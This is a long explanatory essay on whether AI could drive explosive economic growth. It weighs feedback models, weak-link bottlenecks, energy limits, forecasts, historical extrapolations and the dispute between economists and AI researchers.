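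The result changes when research no longer uses any human hours, because the supply of machines then sets its pace. In *What if we could automate invention?*, a plain account of the model, Clancy concludes that growth accelerates rapidly only if machines take over invention completely. If people still do an important enough part of it, growth stays steady.

A newer model has a much lower threshold for explosive growth. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, describes this model, by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a co-author, in which research in one sector speeds up research in others. In the model, automating 8% of tasks in every sector doubles steady growth, and automating 13% makes growth explosive. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production, because returns to research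 have diminished far less in hardware than elsewhere. Reasonable models can give thresholds of both 13% and 100% because they differ on how far plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work.

Research on AI itself is the most direct version of the loop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from a common formula for it:

yearly increase in A = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

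Here A is the efficiency of AI systems, so doubling A doubles the AI labour from the same computers. λ measures how much more researchers achieve when there are more of them, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 23%, and efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 19%.

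Ord objects that the formula treats every improvement as taking effect at once. In practice, developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, an endless series of generations fits into 24 months. But if every generation takes at least a month, there are at most twelve a year, and efficiency stays finite at every date.

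Growth of this second kind can still be faster than any exponential, and could easily pass 30% a year. Ord's argument is therefore a reason to think a singularity is less likely, but it doesn't rule out an explosion in AI capability. The argument is also about the efficiency of AI, and economists disagree about how much of the gains in efficiency would reach the rest of the economy.

### Weak links

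The main reason to expect only a small effect is that production requires many different tasks, and a shortage of one can hold back the rest. In Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, which appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that summer, the example is computing. An economist today has 100 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, while people still decide which matrix to invert. (Jones joined the AI company Anthropic after finishing the article.)

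Jones works with an elasticity of substitution of one half, which makes tasks hard to replace with one another. If output starts at 1, and tasks that account for a share s of costs become x times as productive, output becomes

1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

As x goes to infinity, s/x approaches zero and output approaches 1/(1−s). The table shows the results and how much the full gain would add to annual growth if it arrived over ten or thirty years.

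| Cost share of the improved tasks (s) | Output if they become 10 times as productive | Output if they become infinitely productive | Added growth over 10 years (% a year) | Added growth over 30 years (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 26 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 | 58 | 17 |

Eliminating 2% of costs raises output by only 2%, however good the machines are. Eliminating 90% multiplies output by ten, and eliminating 99% multiplies it by a hundred, so most of the possible gain comes from the last few tasks. Tasks also take up a smaller share of spending as they improve. When half of all tasks by cost become ten times as productive, their share falls from 50% to 9%, so the next tenfold improvement raises output far less. This helps explain how computing power could grow exponentially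 for sixty years without lifting American economic growth.

Jones expects AI's effect on growth to fall somewhere between a large acceleration and business as usual. Over several decades, automating nearly all the weak links could push growth above 5% a year. The effect would be modest in the next decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of the article. Even if growth doesn't accelerate, AI could matter a great deal, because American growth might fall below 2% without it.

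In a simulation by Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti, output is only 4% higher by 2040, a gain of less than 0.3% a year, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses the simulation to show that weak links account for much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers.

The results depend heavily on the elasticity. If half of all tasks by cost become 1,000 times as productive, output almost doubles at an elasticity of one half, but rises 32-fold at an elasticity of one. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity between capital and labour is at most one today, which supports weak links as a description of the present economy. But that evidence concerns looms, lorries and computers, each of which could do only a few tasks, so it is a poor guide to machines that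 could move on to whichever task had become the bottleneck.

*AI and explosive growth redux*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports results from its GATE model that are very different from those of Jones's formula. In GATE, world growth passes 20% a year when AI does about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it does between 50% and 70%. Under Jones's formula, making 30% of tasks, weighted by cost, infinitely productive would raise output by only 43% in total. Epoch AI accepts that no single model captures every bottleneck, but says that economists who keep adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal may be building in the answer they expected.

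### Regulation, land and energy

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the best-known review of the objections, identifies three possible causes of growth about ten times as fast as today's. First, an AI workforce could restore the old feedback from output to ideas. Second, that workforce could expand very quickly. Third, replacing people with machines could raise output sharply if it happened within a few years. The third cause needs no feedback. In the table above, a tenfold gain over ten years adds 26% a year and then stops, so explosive growth would not have to begin a lasting acceleration.

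They weigh these against nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks, the pace of automation and the difficulty of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some would delay the use of AI, while others would limit how much it could achieve, and the size of that limit can be calculated.

If laws required people to do tasks that make up 10% of costs, output could rise at most tenfold under Jones's formula until people became more productive at those tasks. Custom could have the same effect. Trammell and Korinek list childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI as work that people may keep wanting other people to do. But a tenfold rise over thirty years would still mean growth of 8% a year. Such rules would therefore be more likely to limit the eventual gain than to prevent several decades of unusually fast growth. A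 general ban on advanced AI could prevent both the gain and the fast growth.

Less than 5% of income goes to land and other natural resources. Trammell and Korinek see no sign of that share rising appreciably, so they doubt that resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface, and with enough energy, miners can extract scarce metals from low-grade rock.

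However, explosive growth would reach energy limits much sooner. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take nearly 290 years to match all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, but at 30% a year it would take about 32. More efficient machines could let output grow faster than energy use. Even so, energy is a strong reason to think that explosive growth can't last long in its first form, though only a weak reason to think that it can't begin.

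### The dispute over double-digit growth

Several people at AI companies expect very fast growth soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, advises people to allow for an economy that doubles in the 2030s. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They argue this even though they think AI capabilities are already exploding, and they stress that a textbook growth model can easily produce an explosion in output too.

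They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. People would be twice as rich if growth averaged 4.7% a year, and ten times as rich if it averaged 16.6%. Since growth would rise gradually, it would have to be above these averages in the later years. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the remaining ten for people to be twice as rich.

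In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to hold at once:

- AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes, rather than on human services or scarce goods.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it.
- AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI has to automate research, so that technology improves explosively.

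The second point is the weak-links argument from the buyer's side. The economist Diane Coyle raises the third in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026). She objects that most studies are about how much AI could produce and few are about what people would want it for.

Not all five are necessary. Fast enough automation could bring a few years of double-digit growth even with no change in research. But in the earlier example, where technology kept improving at its old rate, growth climbed to 10% slowly. This suggests that Moll and Imas are right about the next 15 years unless AI greatly speeds up research or takes over most other work very quickly.

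Anthropic's economists get double-digit growth only in their most extreme scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three paths to 2030, in which American growth reaches 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. On the fastest path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Coyle compares the 15.4% growth rate with China's during its quarter-century of rapid development. China's growth shows that a large country can build factories and cities at something like that pace, but China could copy technology that already existed elsewhere.

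*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (MacAskill, Albanie and colleagues, 2026) set out the terms of a bet in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others, who expect faster growth, staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho that American output per person will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump would not count. At those odds the bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above 20%, so MacAskill's side need not think explosive growth is likely. If growth reached only 12%, Moll would win the bet, but the result would still contradict his and Imas's argument.

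In surveys, economists tend to agree with Moll and Imas. In one that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. The organisers had shown them growth rates for the twentieth century but not the longer record, and had not mentioned AI. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups still disagree, even when they have incentives to agree, because they start from different assumptions about how the world changes rather than about AI. An economist who starts from 150 years of 2% growth needs far more evidence to expect an acceleration than someone who starts from ten thousand years of rising growth.

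### What AI has done for research and output so far

AI's ability to do research work has grown very quickly, beginning with software. Jones cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of the longest programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a person would take. The figure was 9 seconds in 2020, 11 minutes in June 2024 and 12 hours by the middle of 2026, which amounts to a doubling every four months since June 2024. AI systems also propose experiments and prove theorems, and Ord lists cases in which they have improved the methods developers use to build AI.

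The output figures show nothing comparable. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, well below the 3% of the computer boom around 2000. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, prefers a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. On that measure, growth over the year was 0.2%. American output grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, below the 2.1% forecasters had expected, according to *AI正在重写经济增长* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. In late November, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that AI's productivity boom had yet to arrive.

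The Huxiu article also responds to the investor Cathie Wood, who predicted double-digit American growth because the use of AI models, measured by the amount of text they process, had risen 25-fold in a year. Economic output measures value added, which need not rise as fast as usage. Companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable around 2000, and much of it went unused for years. AI can also lower the price of what it produces, so a large increase in quantity adds little to spending.

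These figures are strong evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about whether it had a small effect. In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, while the two productivity figures for late 2025 differ by 1.6 points because of how statisticians measure and adjust them. Weak links, Galor's hidden build-up and the early years of a new growth mode would all produce weak statistics at this stage, as would an AI boom that never raises growth much.

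Some links in the feedback loop are easier to observe than others. Output already pays for more machines, and the head of the International Monetary Fund says that AI investment is keeping world growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). That spending counts as output when companies build the data centres, however useful the machines turn out to be. AI systems are also taking over some of the work of producing ideas. The statistics do not yet show those ideas raising productivity across the economy. With electricity, that effect took decades to appear, because factories had to reorganise before small electric motors were much use to them.

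## What the historical record allows us to forecast

The statistics do not yet show whether AI is changing growth, so forecasts depend heavily on how growth has changed in the past. Even a forecaster with no theory of AI must choose which part of the record to extend. Halperin describes this as a choice of prior, the belief a forecaster starts from before considering the specifics of the case. One option is the last 150 years, in which American income per person grew by about 2% a year. The other is the record of world output, whose doubling time has fallen from about 100,000 years to a few decades.

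### Income per person and total output

These two anchors measure different things. Population growth accounted for most growth in output until 1820, so the early acceleration in output mostly reflected faster population growth.

Population growth, which drove economic growth for most of the record, is now slowing. World population is growing by 0.83% a year, so for output to grow by 30% in a year, income per person would have to grow by about 29%. Extending the long acceleration into the future therefore relies on a theory as well as an extrapolation, because it assumes that income per person, or machines that raise it, will drive growth as population did.

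Using income per person throughout doesn't settle the choice, because its growth has also accelerated and looks steady only if the series starts in the late nineteenth century. Halperin's rounded growth rates are 0.01% a year before industrialization, 0.1% from around 1750, 1% from around 1870 and 2% today. Coefficient Giving finds a similar long-run acceleration in American, English and French income per person, though it considers total world output the stronger argument for explosive growth.

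Steady growth in income per person also lacks a secure explanation. Roodman notes that population growth is its most plausible source, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Income per person nevertheless grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1820 onward. He therefore can't rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure from the long acceleration, or a step towards slower growth. Rising research effort may have kept growth steady, but research effort can't keep rising forever.

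### What each extrapolation yields

| Method | Record it extends | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | American income per person over 150 years | World output growth settles at 2.5% a year or less |
| Roodman's equation | World output since 10,000 BCE | Even odds of 30% growth by 2043 and infinite output by 2047 |
| Hanson's growth modes | The changes to farming and to industry | A new mode within a century, doubling output in two weeks or less |

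Steady growth has been the best short-term forecast of the three, because Roodman's equation and Hanson's preferred one both imply that the economy recently grew about twice as fast as it actually did.

Over longer periods, forecasts of steady growth have sometimes been badly wrong. World output grew by 0.31% a year between 1500 and 1820. A forecaster in 1820 who extended that rate to 2019 would have predicted output of about $1.4 trillion in 1990 dollars, but actual output was $73.6 trillion.

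In his report for Coefficient Giving, Davidson gives some weight to both steady growth and acceleration. He relies more on steady growth for the near future, because its data are more recent and more accurate. For longer forecasts he gives increasing weight to acceleration, because it comes from a longer series. This second choice is harder to defend, because a long series is more informative only if its early figures are good enough to show a trend, and the population figures before 1500 are not.

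### Counting past changes without a theory

Davidson also describes what he calls the ignorance story, in which someone distrusts every model of growth but still knows that growth has sped up greatly in the past. He thinks 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out that growth will speed up again.

In Roodman's data, world output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Each threshold is ten times the one before, so the next would be 30%.

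A simple way to turn these dates into a probability is to assume that growth has the same chance of passing a new mark every year. If it passed n marks in the last P years, the chance that it passes the next one within T years is

1 − e^(−n × T / P)

Growth has passed three marks in the roughly 12,000 years since 10,000 BCE. At that average rate, the chance that it passes another in the 74 years until 2100 is about 2% (3 × 74 / 12,025 ≈ 0.018).

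The same formula works if P and T count doublings of world output instead of years. Output has doubled nearly 16 times since 10,000 BCE, and would double another 2.6 times by 2100 if it grew by 2.5% a year. The table gives the results for several starting dates.

| Start of the record | Marks passed since then | Chance of 30% growth by 2100, counting years | Chance by 2100, counting doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
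| 10,000 BCE | 3 | 2% | 39% |
| 1 CE | 2 | 7% | 40% |
| 1500 | 1 | 13% | 27% |
| 1820 | 1 | 30% | 32% |
| 1920 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The same three dates give estimates from 0% to 40%. Counting years and counting doublings both rely on theoretical assumptions. Counting years assumes that a century of modern research is no more likely to change growth than a century of early farming. Counting doublings avoids that assumption, but it assumes that growth changes more often when the economy grows faster, which is close to what the feedback theories claim.

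The zeros in the last row are an artefact of the formula, which gives zero chance to anything that did not happen during the chosen period. Another rule of thumb uses only how long a trend has lasted. If it has lasted P years, the chance that it lasts another T years is P / (P + T). For 150 years of steady growth, that gives a 67% chance of lasting until 2100 and a 33% chance of ending sooner, with either slower or faster growth.

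The dates are uncertain. Growth passed 0.3% in 1400, during the recovery from the Black Death, then fell to 0.24% in the sixteenth century and about 0.13% in the seventeenth. It did not stay above 0.3% until about 1700. Dating the 0.3% mark to 1700 instead of 1400 raises the yearly estimate for a record starting in 1500 from 13% to 25%. The date of 5000 BCE depends on the growth rates that McEvedy and Jones assumed for early farmers.

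Davidson also points out that the gaps between the marks have shortened, and that naively extending this pattern would put 30% growth within a few decades of 3% growth. The first gap was about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had shortened in the same proportion, it would have lasted about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% around 1940.

The forecast date depends on which events are chosen. Roodman cites François Meyer, who in 1947 identified upswings in human development in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. Each gap is about 40% as long as the one before, so the next upswing would have come around 2010.

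### Clancy's test of the British precedent

Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, argues that a common reply to people who find forecasts of 20% growth incredible is misleading. The reply is that someone in the 1700s would have been just as wrong to dismiss modern growth. Growth in British income per person rose roughly fifteenfold, from about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 to about 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, so a tenfold increase today might seem to have a precedent.

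Clancy first argues that single years of growth at ten times the old average, which is only 0.7% a year, were already fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began. If, for illustration, yearly growth followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.07% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it would exceed 0.7% in about 45% of years.

His second point is that years with growth ten times the average are much rarer today. For the world economy, ten times the average would be about 30%, but the best year since 1950 in Roodman's data reached only 7.3%. People in the 1700s had already seen years of growth as fast as what came later, and would have found only its persistence new. Growth of 20% or 30% would be new in both speed and persistence.

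Clancy compares the British acceleration with the normal yearly variation in growth. In the invented example, the rise from 0.07% to 1.02% is 0.95 percentage points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Applying the same method to modern data, he finds that a comparable acceleration would raise growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year.

From 2%, that is a rise of 0.8 percentage points, slightly less than Britain's 0.95. Clancy's method therefore gives almost the same answer as assuming that an industrial revolution adds about one percentage point to growth. Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, says that the spread of broadband internet added about that much to American growth in the late 1990s. A modern industrial revolution on Clancy's scale would add a similar amount permanently.

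Ratios become unstable when the starting rate is close to zero, which is one reason to prefer percentage points. In the national accounts, English income per person grew by 0.14% a year between 1300 and 1600, which would make the later acceleration about sevenfold instead of fifteenfold. If the true rate was 0.02%, the acceleration was about fiftyfold. The rise in percentage points changes much less, from 0.88 in the first case to 1.0 in the second.

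A weakness of the argument is that much of the yearly variation in a farming economy came from the weather. A normal harvest after a terrible one produces a high growth rate, but only returns the economy to where it was. Suppose harvests randomly move income about 5% above or below its trend without affecting the trend. Yearly growth then has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Average growth over fifty years has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, because only the first and last harvests affect it. A rise of 0.95 points is therefore small compared with the yearly variation, but it is almost seven standard deviations of the fifty-year average.

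Actual long-run averages varied more than in this example. English income per person shrank by 0.09% a year between the 1400s and the 1550s, and grew by 0.73% a year in the decades after the Black Death. Growth of 1.02% was still higher than any long-run average before 1700, and it came while population was rising, unlike the growth after the plague. Yearly volatility therefore makes the Industrial Revolution look less unusual than it was.

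Correcting for this still does not give us a precedent for tenfold growth. British growth rose by only slightly more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the earlier long-run averages. American growth has also been steady when averaged over several decades. If those averages differ by less than a percentage point, a comparable rise today would again be about a point or less.

Neither measure of volatility shows how fast an economy could grow. Nineteenth-century growth relied on coal, factories and schooling, and no one could have predicted their effects from variation in medieval harvests. Modern volatility likewise can't show what would happen if machines did most research. Clancy gives a good reply to anyone who cites the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for a tenfold acceleration, but he doesn't refute arguments for one that start from what AI can do.

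### Whether the forecast needs continuous acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect a growth explosion than the hyperbolic trend suggests. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman's who writes the blog Cold Takes, asked what would remain of the case for expecting one if better data proved Garfinkel right.

Karnofsky accepts that Roodman's extrapolation would then fail. But he thinks the main alternative is a series of growth modes, and Hanson's version also leads to a dramatic acceleration this century. He quotes Hanson's point that even an unusually slow new mode, with output doubling every two years, would be brief. Twenty doublings, more than in any past mode, would take forty years and make the economy about a million times as large. Hanson doubts that the economy could grow much further without reaching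 fundamental limits.

Karnofsky adds that the theoretical argument for AI-driven growth doesn't depend on the historical pattern. His overall case would be "some amount weaker" if growth had not accelerated continuously, because he uses the historical record as evidence that feedback from output to ideas can work in practice.

He also uses history to answer the objection that anyone who predicts a break from constant growth must meet a very high standard of proof. Either continuous acceleration or a series of growth modes would show that growth rates can change greatly.

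This last argument is the strongest because it depends on only one large change in the past, so it holds even if the Industrial Revolution was a one-time event. His replacement forecast also assumes that new growth modes keep arriving in a fairly regular pattern. If the change happened only once, history makes explosive growth harder to dismiss but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

### Why economists and AI researchers disagree

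Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). After ten years, output would be about 1% higher than without AI under the low forecast and more than ten times as large under the high one.

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compiled forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. Asterisk reports that almost all the economists and institutions in his collection expect an effect below 3% a year, while people who work on AI expect much more, in some cases 30%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more within a decade.

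Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, already disagreed with AI experts about future growth before the current AI boom. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median answer was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts.

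The participants then exchanged arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold. In a follow-up, 22 people who disagreed about AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments in a way that side accepted, but their forecasts did not converge either.

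*Asterisk* attributes this both to weak arguments and to different starting beliefs, which people form from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. Suppose, for example, that both groups see evidence that is four times as likely if 15% growth is coming as it would be otherwise. By the rules of probability, someone who began by giving such growth a 25% chance should move to 57%, but someone who began at 2.5% should move only to 9%. Evidence strong enough to bring the second person to 50% would bring the first to 93%.

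Different readings of history could produce a gap of this size. In the calculation with Davidson's dates, which used a higher threshold of 30% growth, changing the starting date or counting doublings instead of years moved the estimate from 2% to 40%. But there are other explanations for the disagreement.

Some disagreements about future growth are about the present economy, and people could have them even if they agreed completely about the past. One is the dispute over weak links that Coey describes. Moll and Imas also suspect that people who expect double-digit growth extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI is changing work quickly, to an economy where most work is different. They mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant growth models as well.

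Some of the disagreement is also about timing. Moll and Imas argue against double-digit growth only for the next 10 to 15 years, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Someone could agree with them and still share the AI experts' 25% estimate for the rest of the century.

The survey that Davidson cites is more suggestive of anchoring to the recent past. Its organisers showed economists only twentieth-century growth rates, and the economists' average forecast for growth in world income per person until 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If their beliefs followed a bell curve with those values, they gave average growth above 5% a chance of about 0.4%. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. However, economists already knew the 2% trend, so the survey can't separate the effect of seeing the figures from the effect of their training. A better test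 would randomly assign economists to see growth rates for either the twentieth century or the whole period since 10,000 BCE, then ask both groups how likely explosive growth is.
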